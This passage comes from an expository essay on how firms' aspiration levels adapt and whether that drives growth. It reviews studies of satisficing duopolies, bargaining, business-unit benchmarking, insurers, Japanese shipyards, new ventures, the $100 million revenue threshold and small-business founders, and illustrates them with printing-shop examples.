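The outcome reverses if firms compare themselves only with their direct competitors. Dixon contrasted his model with Fernando Vega-Redondo's 1997 model, in which the firms in a single market imitate whichever of them earns most. They end up at the Walrasian outcome, where the price is so low that no firm gains by selling more.

Suppose two firms have no costs and the market price is 1 minus their total output. If each produces 0.25, the price is 0.50 and each earns 0.125. One firm then raises its output to 0.35. The price falls to 0.40, and the larger firm earns 0.14 while its rival earns 0.10. The rival copies the increase, the price falls to 0.30, and both earn 0.105, less than at the start. At each step the firm with more output looks more successful, so imitation continues until the price reaches zero.

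A firm in Dixon's economy would abandon this contest once its profit fell below that of firms in other markets. So firms that watch each other can end up with high profits or no profit, depending on which firms they compare themselves with.

### Players who compare only with their own past

Players can cooperate without comparing themselves with others. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied two players who repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma and judge each payoff against an aspiration level based on their own experience. After each round, a player's level moves toward the payoff just received. A satisfied player repeats the same action, while a player who falls short may switch, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. Small random trembles occasionally shift a player's level. If levels adjust slowly enough and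 trembles are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run.

The two printing shops could both be undercutting and have come to see a profit of 1 as normal. A tremble then lifts one shop's aspiration level to 1.2, so it becomes dissatisfied and tries higher prices. It earns 0 while its rival earns 3, which raises the rival's level. When the first shop goes back to undercutting, a profit of 1 is too little for both. If both then happen to raise prices in the same month, each earns 2 and stops searching.

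A tremble can also break up cooperation, but the shops then start with levels near 2. Updating has to be slow so that they have plenty of time to return to high prices before those levels fall too far. If they closed half the gap each period, three periods of earning 1 would bring a level of 2 down to about 1.13, and the shops could soon accept undercutting as normal. If they closed 1% of the gap each period, the level would still be about 1.97.

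Without the trembles, two shops that have learned to expect 1 would have no reason to change. Inertia, meaning some chance of repeating an unsatisfactory action, helps when two shops both do badly if they specialize in the same work. Suppose both print wedding invitations, are dissatisfied, and switch to hospital forms. If dissatisfied firms always switched, the two would end up doing the same work again every month. With inertia, one may stay while the other switches.

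The result can depend on when aspiration levels adjust. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) let players keep their levels fixed over many plays before adjusting them. Some of these processes settle on efficient outcomes, but others settle on "protected" equilibria, in which neither player can hurt the other by changing strategy alone. Mutual undercutting is such an equilibrium, because a shop that raises its prices alone only helps its rival.

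### Bargaining over a fixed amount

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can raise their levels from 1 to 2. *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) applies the same kind of rule to a conflict in which one player's gain is often the other's loss. A proposer can offer an equal split, which pays each player 2, or demand 3 and leave 1 for the responder. If the responder refuses the unequal split, both get nothing.

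Napel proved that the frequency of refusals approaches zero as trembles become rarer and updating slows. The theory doesn't predict which of the two efficient splits will prevail. That depends on how far trembles can move each player's level, and if they are wide enough, both splits keep recurring. Without trembles, the players could settle permanently on refusal, with both levels at zero.

He also simulated cases far from these limits. In the main simulation, each player closed 20% of the gap per period, experienced a tremble about once every 20 periods and repeated an unsatisfactory action at least 70% of the time.

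| Outcome | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff | Share of periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2 | 2 | 61.8% |
| Unequal split | 3 | 1 | 36.7% |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 1.5% |

The pair stayed with one split for long stretches and then moved to the other. When they moved from the equal to the unequal split, the proposer's aspiration level rose from 2 toward 3 and the responder's fell from 2 toward 1. Both were then satisfied again, with the same total.

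A player did better by being slow to lower his level and slow to abandon an action after a serious disappointment. Frequent, large trembles in his level also helped, because an upward tremble can start a fight for a better split, while a downward one usually does no harm because the other player doesn't notice it. But when both players were very stubborn, refusals became more common and their combined payoff fell. If these results carry over to companies, the firm that lowers its level most slowly will tend to gain at the expense of more accommodating rivals, even if none of them tries to maximize.

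### Sellers who state what they want to earn

These models assume that firms satisfice. *Satisficing in sales competition* (Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people in a duopoly actually do, in an experiment published in 2011 as *Satisficing search versus aspiration adaptation in sales competition*. The sellers were 128 students in Jena, Germany, randomly paired anew in each of 24 periods. The price was a demand figure minus the two sellers' total sales, and demand was equally likely to be weak (12), medium (24) or strong (48).

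Before learning the demand, each seller chose a quantity for each of the three cases, predicted the other seller's quantities and stated the profits that would satisfy her. Her plan counted as satisficing if, given her predictions, it would bring at least the stated profit in all three cases. In the first 12 periods, the software made sellers revise any plan that failed this test. In the last 12, it notified them of the failure but let them keep the plan.

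In the first phase, 77% of plans passed on the first attempt. When sellers had to revise a failed plan, 66% of the changes were to the stated profits, and the rest were split about evenly between their own quantities and their predictions. In the second phase, more than 60% of sellers satisficed in every period, although they didn't have to. Of the 128 sellers, 61 did so throughout or at least from the fourth period on, and 14 never did.

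Few sellers maximized. Only about 8% of choices in the first phase and 10% in the second were best replies to the seller's own predictions. In about 3% of choices, the seller also stated a profit as high as they could expect. Satisficing sellers stated profits that were, on average, clearly below what they could expect from their own plans.

Aspirations nevertheless rose, as the averages show:

| Demand | Stated profit, first phase | Stated profit, second phase | Most that both sellers could earn each |
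|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 13.9 | 21.4 | 18 |
| Medium | 55.4 | 70.6 | 72 |
| Strong | 221.8 | 239.9 | 288 |

Aspiration levels rose within the first phase for all three kinds of demand, while sellers still made few optimal choices. The jump between phases is harder to interpret, because in the second phase sellers could state profits that their plans would not deliver. With weak demand, the average aspiration level was higher than what two equal sellers could both have earned, which puts it above the cap in Dixon's model.

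The payment rule may also have distorted the answers. Half the time, sellers were paid for the accuracy of their predictions. Otherwise they received the highest of their three stated profits that their actual profit had reached, so stating a cautious figure gave them some protection if profits were low. Berninghaus and colleagues doubted that this fully explained the low figures, because sellers in a related experiment with three firms also asked for less than they could expect, even though caution was less useful there.

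The experiment supports the assumption that many people satisfice in a market, but not the prediction of collusion. Average sales were close to the Cournot–Nash quantities of 4, 8 and 16, and were slightly lower only when demand was strong. Joint-profit maximization would have required 3, 6 and 12. These results don't refute Dixon or Karandikar and colleagues, whose players keep the same partner and have unlimited time, because the experimenters changed the pairs every period to discourage collusion.

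### Business units compared with each other

Companies also deliberately compare their own units and managers. *Regulating Organizational Search*, an undated working paper by Baumann, Eggers and Stieglitz, cites a finding that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use this kind of competitive benchmarking. The paper simulates a company whose units take their targets from each other's performance. Every unit always works equally hard, so the comparison affects only whether it refines its current technology or looks for a new one.

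Under such a rule, whenever units perform unequally, some are satisfied and others are dissatisfied. Suppose a company owns three printing shops that earn $90,000, $80,000 and $60,000, and each must match the average of the other two. The first two pass and the third fails. If all three profits double or halve, the same shops pass and the same shop fails. A general rise in profit can satisfy all three shops only if it makes their profits equal.

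Baumann and colleagues found that this division can be useful. The successful units keep improving what works while the others explore, and a random bad year is less likely to make a good unit give up its technology, particularly if the same shock hits the other units. The advantage is greatest when the units' products complement one another. It shrinks or disappears in fast-changing or resource-rich environments, in companies with very few units, and where the units do different kinds of work. In a fast-changing market, the leading unit may be satisfied with its rank while its results get worse.

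Real managers may respond less neatly than these simulated units. Baumann and colleagues cite a study of mutual funds by Aleksandra Kacperczyk and colleagues (2015), in which managers who trailed others in their own company took more risk, while those who trailed outsiders made changes that didn't necessarily add risk. A company that ranks its units to keep them alert could therefore lead them to take risks it didn't want.

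### Whose level goes up

Comparison alone moves aspiration levels closer together. If three independent shops earn $60,000, $75,000 and $90,000, and each sets its level halfway between its own profit and the group's average of $75,000, their levels are $67,500, $75,000 and $82,500. The weakest shop wants more than it earns and the strongest would be satisfied with less, but the average level still equals the average profit. The bank branches that Mezias and colleagues studied fit this pattern.

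The result depends on how the weakest shop closes its gap. If it finds better work and earns $75,000 without hurting the others, the average rises to $80,000 and the levels become $77,500, $77,500 and $85,000. All three levels have gone up, even though the strongest shop has earned nothing extra. Levels rise this way in Dixon's economy, and they can keep rising only as long as firms find improvements that don't come at each other's expense.

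If the weakest shop instead takes $15,000 worth of business from the strongest, all three earn $75,000 and their levels all become $75,000. One level has risen, one has fallen and one is unchanged, much as in Napel's bargaining game. If the shops start a price war, as in Vega-Redondo's market, their profits and profit levels can all fall while each shop prints more than before.

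## How rising aspirations turn into growth in size

A higher profit target doesn't by itself lead to growth in size, because profit can rise without the firm getting larger. If the printing shop manager's standard rises from $75,000 to $85,000, she can raise prices slightly, waste less paper, or hire a seventh employee who brings in $10,000 more than he costs. Only hiring makes the shop larger, and the target gives her no reason to prefer it to the other two.

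How she measures success also matters. If the shop has assets worth $500,000, a profit of $75,000 is a return of 15%. A second press that costs $100,000 and adds $10,000 a year would raise the profit to $85,000 but lower the return to about 14.2%. A manager who looks at dollars of profit would buy the press, while one who looks at the return on assets would think it made the firm's performance worse. A rising aspiration level for returns can therefore keep a firm small.

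Something else has to connect the profit target to size. The firm may have a separate aspiration level for size, which its managers turn to once profit is satisfactory. Or its managers may have spare time and skills that they can use only if the business grows.

### A separate aspiration level for size

In *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, Greve (2008) proposed that managers form an aspiration level for size by comparing their firm with others. Because managers attend to goals one at a time, how much they act on size depends on whether they are already satisfied with profit. Greve tested this on general insurers, which cover risks such as fire and accidents, and found that firms grew more when they were below their aspiration level for size, especially if they had met their performance goals. Keum and Ryan describe the effect as faster growth in assets toward a social reference point.

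Suppose comparable printing shops average ten employees, and the manager has come to think that her shop, with six, is too small. If the shop earns $66,000 in a year, she spends her time on the profit shortfall, but if it earns $80,000, she has time to think about being four employees below the average.

Once a firm has met its profit target, its managers can therefore start searching for ways to grow if it is still below its size target. The firm can satisfice on both goals and still expand after every good year until it is as large as its peers.

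Its peers may be growing too, however. In the next example, three shops have 4, 6 and 14 employees. Each round, a shop below the group's average closes half the gap, while a shop above the average keeps its staff. (Fractions stand for part-time workers.)

| Round | Shop A | Shop B | Shop C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 14 | 9 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 14 | 11.6 |
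| 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 14 | 13.0 |

The two smaller shops raise the average by growing, which leaves them below it again. They keep growing towards 14 employees, the size of the largest shop, even though they aim only for the average. If the largest shop cut staff as readily as the others hired, all three would end up with 8. This growth happens because firms are reluctant to shrink, and it stops at the size of the largest firm unless that firm grows for some other reason.

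The insurers' growth also has simpler explanations. Larger firms tend to grow more slowly, a pattern for which Keum and Ryan cite Greve's study. A firm smaller than the average of its peers is usually small, so it might grow quickly even if its managers never compared it with other firms. Profit also provides money for expansion, and an insurer needs capital to back the policies it sells. A small, profitable insurer could grow fastest because it has both room and money to grow.

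One could separate these explanations by comparing two insurers with the same size and finances, one with large peers and the other with small peers. If managers have a social aspiration level for size, the insurer with large peers should grow faster. Even then, its managers' aspiration level would be high because other firms are large, not because they had become used to their own firm's success.

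### Managers with time to spare

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose explained why a firm might grow even without a size target. Managers need a lot of time to plan and start a new activity. Once it becomes routine, they have spare time and know more than before. The firm is already paying them, so it can use that time on a new product or market at little extra cost. Resources also come in whole units. A firm with enough work for one and a half managers may have to hire two, which gives it a reason to find more work for them.

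Suppose a hospital contract takes the manager of the printing shop 20 hours a week in its first year and 5 in its second. She can use the extra 15 hours to start printing school yearbooks. If she hires a supervisor for the yearbooks, he will also have time to spare once he has learned the job. The shop can grow this way many times while the profit she considers satisfactory stays at $75,000.

In Penrose's account, managers also limit how fast a firm can grow, but not how large it eventually becomes. New managers have to learn to work with the existing ones, and teaching them leaves the existing managers less time for expansion.

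Managers with spare time may work less instead of using it to expand the firm. In *The growth of the firm*, Joseph and Wilson (2018) point out that most theories of growth assume that growth depends on what managers pay attention to, but don't explain how. They use Motorola during a period of sustained growth to illustrate how a company can direct attention toward new opportunities, through means such as appointing particular managers, building prototypes and giving divisions formal charters. In their account, attention patterns can also cause tension between managers that leads the company to create new units.

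A new unit probably gets its own managers and its own targets. If each unit then looks for ways to use its managers' spare time, reorganization can keep expansion going. But examples from a company that was already growing can't show how often managers use freed attention to pursue growth rather than something else.

Penrose's mechanism applies equally to a firm that maximizes. An idle manager costs little extra to use, and a maximizer would put her to work on any project worth more than the additional cost. Growth of this kind is therefore poor evidence that the firm's aspiration level has risen.

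### Shipyards whose returns have fallen

Firms can also expand in response to low profit. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, studied 11 Japanese shipbuilders listed on the stock exchange between 1974 and 1995, with 178 yearly observations. They measured growth in the value of machinery and, more broadly, factory expansion, which also included other real assets and the number of workers. Such expansion is risky because demand for ships fluctuates widely. It was also hard to reverse, because a yard can't easily dispose of its specialized equipment and these companies honored lifetime employment guarantees.

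Audia and Greve predicted that managers of small firms would become cautious when results fell below the firm's aspiration level, because a small firm is closer to its survival point. They expected managers of large firms to be more willing to take risks to close the gap, since a large firm can absorb several bad years.

The results largely supported this prediction. The table shows what the estimates imply for a return on equity 10 percentage points below the firm's historical aspiration level, compared with a return that just meets it.

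| | Smallest firm (538 employees) | Largest firm (78,104 employees) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of machinery | About 7% lower | About 31% higher |
| Factory expansion, in standard deviations | 0.22 lower | 0.21 higher |

The estimated change from caution to expansion comes at about 1,600 employees for machinery and about 6,600 for the broader measure, though both figures are rough. When Audia and Greve measured performance by return on assets, small firms again became cautious, but the largest firm's overall expansion did not change significantly (p = 0.18).

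A shortage of cash could explain why small firms cut back, so Audia and Greve controlled for operating cash flow. They also found that expansion by small firms, but not by large ones, increased total debt and the share of cash from sales that went to interest payments. Managers of small yards evidently had good reason to see expansion in a bad year as dangerous.

The largest firm expanded its factories less as its returns rose further above the historical level. The smallest firm also added less machinery as its return on equity rose. Overall, large firms expanded less than small ones, which Audia and Greve attributed to inertia. These findings count against the idea that a prosperous firm keeps raising its standards and building more factories to meet them.

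The aspiration level that best explained expansion moved very quickly. For return on equity, the old level had a weight of only 0.1, so the new level came almost entirely from the latest result. Suppose a yard has earned 12% for many years, then earns 9% and stays there. In the first year at 9%, its return is 3 percentage points below its aspiration level. The level then drops to 9.3%, so the gap in the second year is only 0.3 points. For a large yard, most of the pressure to expand would come in the first year, even though its returns never recovered.

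The factory, however, remains after the aspiration level has fallen. A large yard that alternates between good and bad years could add capacity in each bad year and keep it through the good ones. It would then keep growing even though its aspiration level for returns only rose and fell. The estimates imply this pattern, but Audia and Greve did not track it, and it would not hold if the yard let old equipment wear out in good years without replacing it.

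Comparisons with other shipbuilders had no significant effect on expansion. Audia and Greve suggested that managers saw their own yard as too different from the others for the comparison to be useful. Insurers may find it easier to compare their size with a competitor's, but the insurer study also used a social aspiration level for size, whereas the shipbuilder study used one for returns.

Sakhartov and Folta's objection about maximizers also applies here. A large yard whose returns have fallen may buy machinery because modern equipment would cut its costs enough to pay for itself. The estimate for the largest firm also depends heavily on Mitsubishi, which was by far the largest of the 11.

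### New ventures that grow to survive

The smallest firms in the shipbuilding study would be large in most other industries. Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2016) studied much smaller firms in *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival*, following 14,760 new Swedish ventures in professional services for their first eight years, or until they closed. Most had started with fewer than two employees. The entrepreneurs could respond to their results by expanding, staying the same size or closing the business.

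When a venture's survival was in danger, its founders were more likely to seek growth than to close it, especially if the venture was older. Founders of larger ventures were less likely to close under threat, but they were also less likely to respond with growth. When results were close to the founders' aspirations, older and larger ventures were less likely to grow. Growth was more common when results fell below aspirations, especially among older or larger ventures, but founders of the youngest and smallest ventures chose to grow when results were above aspirations.

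Several differences may explain why a tiny consultancy expands under threat while a small shipyard cuts back. Hiring one more consultant usually costs much less than extending a factory, and it may bring in new clients within months. A founder whose business is about to close may also see growing as the last chance to save it, while a shipyard with several hundred employees can wait for demand to recover. The two cases also differ in what counts as large. A consultancy with ten employees would be among the larger new ventures but much smaller than any of the shipbuilders.

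Economic models of rational entrepreneurs can explain why the youngest ventures grow after success. A founder starts out not knowing how good her business is, and she learns from good results that it deserves more investment, even if she is still satisfied with her earlier profits. Growth after disappointing results is harder to explain this way, because in these models poor performance leads to closure. A founder with little left to lose may still find a gamble on growth worthwhile, since she would lose the business anyway if she did nothing.

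Wennberg and colleagues also note that most new ventures survive without ever growing. If success regularly made founders want a larger business, and they could act on it, there should be far fewer of these small survivors. Some founders may have wanted to grow but lacked the customers or the money, so small size alone doesn't show that they are content.

### Approaching $100 million in revenue

Outside attention can give much larger companies a growth target. Keum and Ryan studied American public companies approaching $100 million in annual revenue. They expected a company to focus on this figure when reaching it the next year would be difficult but possible, and to return to its usual targets afterward.

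The study used accounting data from 1974 to 2014. It predicted each company's next-year revenue from its current revenue and its average growth over the previous three years. For example, a company with $90 million in revenue and 5% growth would have a predicted revenue of $94.5 million. The study then compared each company's growth when the prediction was just below $100 million with the same company's growth when its revenue was further above or below that threshold, controlling for industry growth, profitability and financial resources.

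Companies within reach of the threshold of $100 million in revenue grew 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points more than their baseline, depending on how Keum and Ryan defined "within reach". The increase was largest for companies with a predicted revenue of $82–97 million, at about $3.5 million in additional revenue. Once companies reached $100 million, their growth returned to the baseline.

An extra $3.5 million would lift a company past the $100 million threshold only if it was already expected to reach about $96.5 million, so the average probably combines a few large jumps with many small or unsuccessful efforts. In one version of the analysis, revenue fell in 18.4% of the yearly observations just below the threshold.

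The companies grew mainly by hiring more employees relative to their revenue and leasing more equipment and property. Evidence that they made more acquisitions was weaker, and the growth result held when companies that made acquisitions were excluded. Capital investment relative to revenue did not change significantly. Many of these fairly small companies had limited access to money, which may have made leasing easier than buying.

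Crossing the threshold brought several benefits:

- More financial analysts covered the company the following year, and newspapers mentioned it more often.
- The share of its stock owned by institutional investors rose by about 1.9 percentage points the following year. The number of such investors also rose, but the number holding more than 5% of the stock did not change significantly.
- The chief executive's bonus rose by 40.3% and the value of shares and similar holdings in the company by 16.4%, while the base salary did not change significantly.

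Large shareholders already know a company well, so it makes sense that a round number attracts mostly smaller ones. The $100 million threshold mattered in both the earlier and later parts of the period, even though $100 million in 1974 was worth about as much as $510 million in 2014. If companies sped up because they had reached a size with real advantages in production, the threshold should have risen with prices. The attention a round number attracts is therefore a more convincing explanation than economies of scale.

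Keum and Ryan found no significant fall in operating margin or return on assets among companies nearing the threshold. Customers did not owe these companies significantly more money relative to revenue, which could have happened if the companies had boosted sales by offering easy credit. Investment in research and in property, plant and equipment did not fall significantly either. Keum and Ryan concluded that companies usually leave some slack in their targets and grow more slowly than they could.

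That conclusion fits satisficing quite well. A firm that can grow by an additional 4 percentage points with no detectable loss of profitability, but normally doesn't, is not growing as fast as possible. But failing to detect a loss doesn't prove there was none. The main sample also included only companies that eventually exceeded $300 million in revenue, which leaves out those that tried to expand and failed. Keum and Ryan got similar growth results when they lowered or dropped this revenue requirement.

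They also didn't observe the companies' goals directly. As a check, they looked at revenue forecasts that managers published, and found unusually many at or just above $100 million and unusually few just below. This suggests that $100 million was a real target for some companies, but only about 10% of companies within reach of it published such forecasts.

Keum and Ryan attribute the faster growth to the attention managers expect from investors, analysts and the press. This is different from getting used to success. Managers who had simply become dissatisfied with $95 million should soon have become dissatisfied with $100 million too and kept up the effort, but growth returned to its usual rate. A manager who maximized her own pay would behave much the same way, since the bonus gives her a good reason to try harder just below the threshold.

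Companies also grew faster near revenues of $10 million, $500 million and $1 billion, but not significantly faster near $200 million, $300 million or $800 million. A company may therefore strive for one conspicuous number after another, with long intervals between them. These bursts account for only a small part of companies' growth, which averaged about 20% a year among those with revenues of $50–150 million in the main sample. At that rate, revenue doubles in under four years.

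### High targets that win resources

Units within a company can also use targets to attract money. In *Setting the Bar* (2018), Keum and Eggers distinguish between the evaluative and allocative roles of aspirations. In the evaluative role, a target is a standard for judging results, which gives managers a reason to keep it low. In the allocative role, it helps whoever controls resources decide where to put them. Headquarters, lenders and investors can't know exactly how well each option will turn out, so they rely partly on the returns managers say they are aiming for, which gives managers a reason to aim high.

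Suppose the owners of a company with two printing shops have $100,000 to invest. One manager sets a target return of 8% on the new money and the other sets 12%. If the owners have little other information, they give the money to the shop with the higher target, which buys a press and hires someone to run it. That shop has grown because of its high target, even if its manager would privately be content with 9%.

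Next year, the first manager may set a target of 13% to avoid losing again, and the second may answer with 14%. Targets can rise this way without either manager becoming used to better results. The risk of missing their targets limits how high managers bid, especially if the owners remember last year's promises and dismiss managers who break them. If the owners consider only the new plans, managers risk much less by making ambitious promises.

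Keum and Ryan suggest that round numbers might have a similar effect inside a company. A division that expects $98 million in revenue could push for $100 million to impress headquarters, while one that expects $113 million has no round number within reach. They did not test this idea.

The shop in this example grows because its owners reward ambitious plans. If they instead gave money to shops with a proven need, the second manager would gain nothing by announcing 12% and could keep her private standard of 9%.

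### Would a firm with a fixed aspiration level have grown as much?

One way to test whether adaptation caused a firm's growth is to ask whether the firm would have grown as much if its aspiration level had not changed. A firm near $100 million in revenue probably would have, because analysts and bonuses reward managers for crossing that threshold whether or not they were content before. The same is true of a unit that announces a high target to get money, and of Penrose's firm with an underused manager.

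The shipyards provide better evidence of adaptation. Audia and Greve tested different speeds of updating and found that levels that closely followed recent returns explained expansion better than slow-moving ones, of which a fixed level is the extreme case. But a maximizer might also pay most attention to recent returns, because they are the best guide to a volatile market. And even if the behavioral explanation is right, the large yards expanded after their returns had fallen below a recent standard, not because success had made them want more.

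An insurer that wants to be as large as the average firm will stop growing when it gets there if the industry is stable, just as it would with a fixed target. In a growing industry, it has to keep expanding to stay average. Greve's finding therefore supports growth through comparison more than growth through habituation, provided that the insurers grew because they were smaller than their peers and not simply because they were small.

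Showing convincingly that firms drift into growth would require a longer record than any of these studies provides. A researcher would have to ask the same managers every year, before they know the next results, what profit and size they consider satisfactory. Adaptation would explain the whole sequence if a good year raised the profit managers considered satisfactory, a later shortfall against that figure led them to build a factory, and they then came to regard the larger firm as the smallest acceptable one. If they built the factory first and raised their standards only afterward, growth would have caused the higher standards.

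## What keeps a target from rising

Most small firms never go through such a sequence. They open with a few people and are still that small years later. Their managers' aspiration levels may have stayed low, or may have risen without the managers acting on them. The difference shows when results get worse. Suppose the printing shop has earned $75,000 for five years and then earns $68,000. A manager whose standard is still the owners' $60,000 won't mind, but one whose standard has risen to $75,000 will start looking for new business, even after years of not getting around to expanding. Upward drift is prevented only when the level itself stays low, because a higher level that managers haven't acted on can still affect what they do when circumstances change.

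### Owners who want a small business

Hurst and Pugsley (2011), in *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, used a survey that asked American founders about their plans. Interviewers screened 31,845 people in the fall of 2005 and found 1,214 who were setting up a business that was not yet operating. In the winter of 2006, they asked these founders to choose between "I want this new business to be as large as possible" and "I want a size I can manage myself or with a few key employees." They followed up every year for four years. The table shows the founders' 2006 answers, including those of founders whose businesses still had revenue in 2010.

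| Answers given in 2006 | All founders (1,214) | Had revenue in 2006 (602) | Still had revenue in 2010 (162) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the business to be as large as possible | 24.3% | 23.0% | 28.3% |
| Employees expected after five years, median | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Employees expected, 75th percentile | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Employees expected, 90th percentile | 29 | 24 | 25 |

The first statement describes a founder who wants to maximize size, because it includes no point at which growth should stop. About three-quarters of founders chose the second, which does include one. But the only limit it offered was a small size, so a founder who wanted to stop at 40 employees had no suitable answer.

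When interviewers asked founders why they were starting a business, 50.5% mentioned nonfinancial benefits such as being their own boss or setting their own hours, and 34.1% mentioned income (they could give two reasons). Founders with these nonfinancial motives were 8.3 percentage points less likely to want a large business than those who wanted to pursue a new product or business idea. If control and flexible hours become harder to keep as a firm grows, these founders have good reason to stop expanding early.

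An owner who wants to stay small is not necessarily a satisficer. Hurst and Pugsley point out that many small businesses belong to dentists, plumbers, beauticians and others whose output depends on their own skill. The most profitable size in such work may be very small, so a dentist who wants to maximize profit may want only a few employees.

A founder's wish to stay small holds down the aspiration level for size but not for profit, since a plumber who never wants to hire anyone can still expect to earn more each year. It is also unclear how long that wish lasts, because Hurst and Pugsley report only what founders wanted in 2006. A founder who wanted three employees before she had any customers may want ten after several good years.

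### Whether small firms merely failed to grow

Interviewers in the founders' survey asked about goals so early that they largely avoided counting owners who are content with a small firm only because they tried to grow and failed. Someone who asks after ten years may hear a modest goal that the owner adopted to make the best of things. About half the founders had some revenue by the first full interview, but their answers hardly differed from the others'. The table implies that roughly 26% of founders without revenue wanted the largest possible business, compared with 23% of those with revenue.

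Among founders who still had revenue in 2010, about 72% had said four years earlier that they wanted a size they could manage. Failed plans for growth therefore don't explain why most of these firms are small, though they may explain the other 28%.

Founders' goals may also have had little relation to how large their firms became. In 2010, nearly all the surviving firms had at most one employee, and Hurst and Pugsley found no statistical difference in size between firms that began with a new idea and firms that began for nonfinancial reasons. This result is hard to reconcile with their introduction, which says that founders without innovative motives were less likely to grow. The small number of survivors would have made a difference hard to detect, and four years may be too short for one to develop. Most founders in the survey wanted small firms all along, but the data can't establish that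 this preference kept the firms small.

A better test would follow founders who wanted a small business and then had an obvious opportunity to expand. Wennberg and colleagues' study of Swedish ventures gives some reason for doubt, because founders of the youngest and smallest ventures tended to choose growth when results exceeded their aspirations.

### Repeating what worked

Success can also make managers stick to what they are doing. In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied what happened to successful firms when the government deregulated their industries. They followed 25 American airlines from 1974 to 1983 (deregulated in 1978) and 125 trucking companies from 1976 to 1985 (deregulated in 1980). They compared each company's return on sales before deregulation with the industry median, then measured how much its strategy varied in the five years after deregulation.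 Their indicators included marketing expenses per mile for airlines and average haul length for truckers. The less these varied, the more persistent they considered the company.

They also ran a laboratory study in which 168 university students each managed a simulated cellular phone company. All began with 7% of the market and a stated goal of 25%. Some received better advice at the start, which made them more successful. During the first eight periods, expanding the sales force and advertising worked well. Deregulation and slower growth then made price cuts and alliances more effective.

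The coefficients below give the estimated change in one variable, in standard deviations, when the other rises by one standard deviation.

| | Airlines | Trucking companies | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of past success on persistence | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Effect of persistence on later change in performance | −0.82 | −0.13 (p < 0.10) | −0.74 |

More successful companies and students changed less, and those that changed less did worse afterward. The second result calls for some caution in the case of the real companies, because Audia and colleagues did not control for past performance when they estimated it. Companies that had been far above the median were the most persistent, and they also had more room to decline.

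In the laboratory study, students' persistence with their methods did not keep their targets down. After the ninth period, each student stated the market share they were aiming for next and the lowest share they would accept. The second figure is close to an aspiration level in the strict sense. The two answers averaged about 11%, well above the starting share, and their sum correlated at 0.71 with the level of success the experimenters had assigned to the student. Students who were more satisfied with their results also stated higher goals (a correlation of 0.61).

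Successful students had larger market shares, so their higher goals may have followed from their results, and the assigned target of 25% may have raised everyone's goals. Even so, students with higher goals persisted more (a coefficient of 0.30), responding to a demanding standard by doing more of what had worked before.

In this simulation, students counted as persistent if they kept enlarging the sales force and the advertising budget, so persistence meant expansion. Airlines before deregulation had also competed mainly by adding flights, although the measure of persistence did not include an airline's size. Whether persistence limits growth therefore depends on the strategy that managers repeat. If the printing shop did well by looking after its regular customers, repeating that strategy keeps it small, but if it did well by opening a second shop, the manager may open a third without reconsidering.

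Persistence thus stops managers from trying something different, but it neither lowers their aspiration level nor reliably stops growth. Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision maker similarly stays with a satisfactory option, but with an aspiration level that approaches the option's payoff without exceeding it.

Managers can also deliberately counter the sense of success that keeps a target from rising. Audia and colleagues recommend that successful companies adopt new goals on which they are not yet doing well, and they give Boeing as an example. Boeing had the largest market share in its industry. To weaken the resulting sense of success, its executives looked instead at the proportion of new aircraft in airlines' fleets, because an airline that keeps flying its old Boeing doesn't need to buy another. This gave them a reason to cut costs drastically, since high prices were the main reason airlines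 put off buying.

### Choosing an easier comparison

Boeing's executives chose a comparison that made them look worse, but managers who want to protect their self-image can, deliberately or not, choose one that makes them look better. Psychologists call this self-enhancement. Audia, Brion and Greve (2015), in *Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations for Evaluating Organizational Performance*, compared people who were trying to feel good about their performance with people who were trying to judge it accurately. Those trying to feel good were more likely to choose comparison organizations that performed worse and were less like their own. A summary of this research by the business school IESE gives the hypothetical example of a car company head who compares the company with makers of household appliances or computer hardware instead of other car makers.

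Comparing itself with weaker firms can lower a firm's aspiration level. Suppose the printing shop manager's standard is $75,000 and the shop earns $66,000. She sets her next standard by weighting the old one at 50%, the shop's latest earnings at 30% and other shops' earnings at 20%. If she looks at similar shops nearby that earn $80,000, her new standard is $73,300. If she looks at struggling shops in another town that earn $60,000, it is $69,300. The second comparison reduces her shortfall from $7,300 to $3,300, even though the shop's earnings are the same.

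However, self-enhancement does little to prevent drift, because managers reach for an easier comparison after bad results, when the level would have fallen anyway. Levels tend to rise after good results, when managers have little to excuse. IESE also warns that managers who flatter themselves may not notice that the firm needs to change. The habit that restrains their targets may therefore also lead them to miss that results no longer meet the owners' mandate.

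Having several goals gives a firm another way to look good. In *The Self-Enhancement Bias and Why We Should Expect Rigidity After Failure*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Audia says that having too many goals can make companies less accountable. If a firm has five independent goals and a 50% chance of meeting each, it has a 97% chance of meeting at least one. A manager who always judges the year by whichever goal went best will almost never see a failure. She has stopped acting on the other four goals, even though none of her five aspiration levels has fallen.

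### Levels that move slowly

A firm's aspiration level may also stay low because its managers give recent results little weight. Greve (2002), in *Sticky Aspirations*, linked this to whether an organization focuses on its current performance or its past record.

The delay can be long. Suppose the printing shop's profit rises permanently from $75,000 to $95,000 and the manager's standard starts at $75,000. The table compares a manager who closes half the gap between the standard and profit each year with one who closes a tenth.

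| Years after the rise | Standard if she closes half the gap | Standard if she closes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $85,000 | $77,000 |
| 5 | $94,375 | $83,190 |
| 10 | $94,980 | $88,026 |
| 20 | $95,000 | $92,568 |

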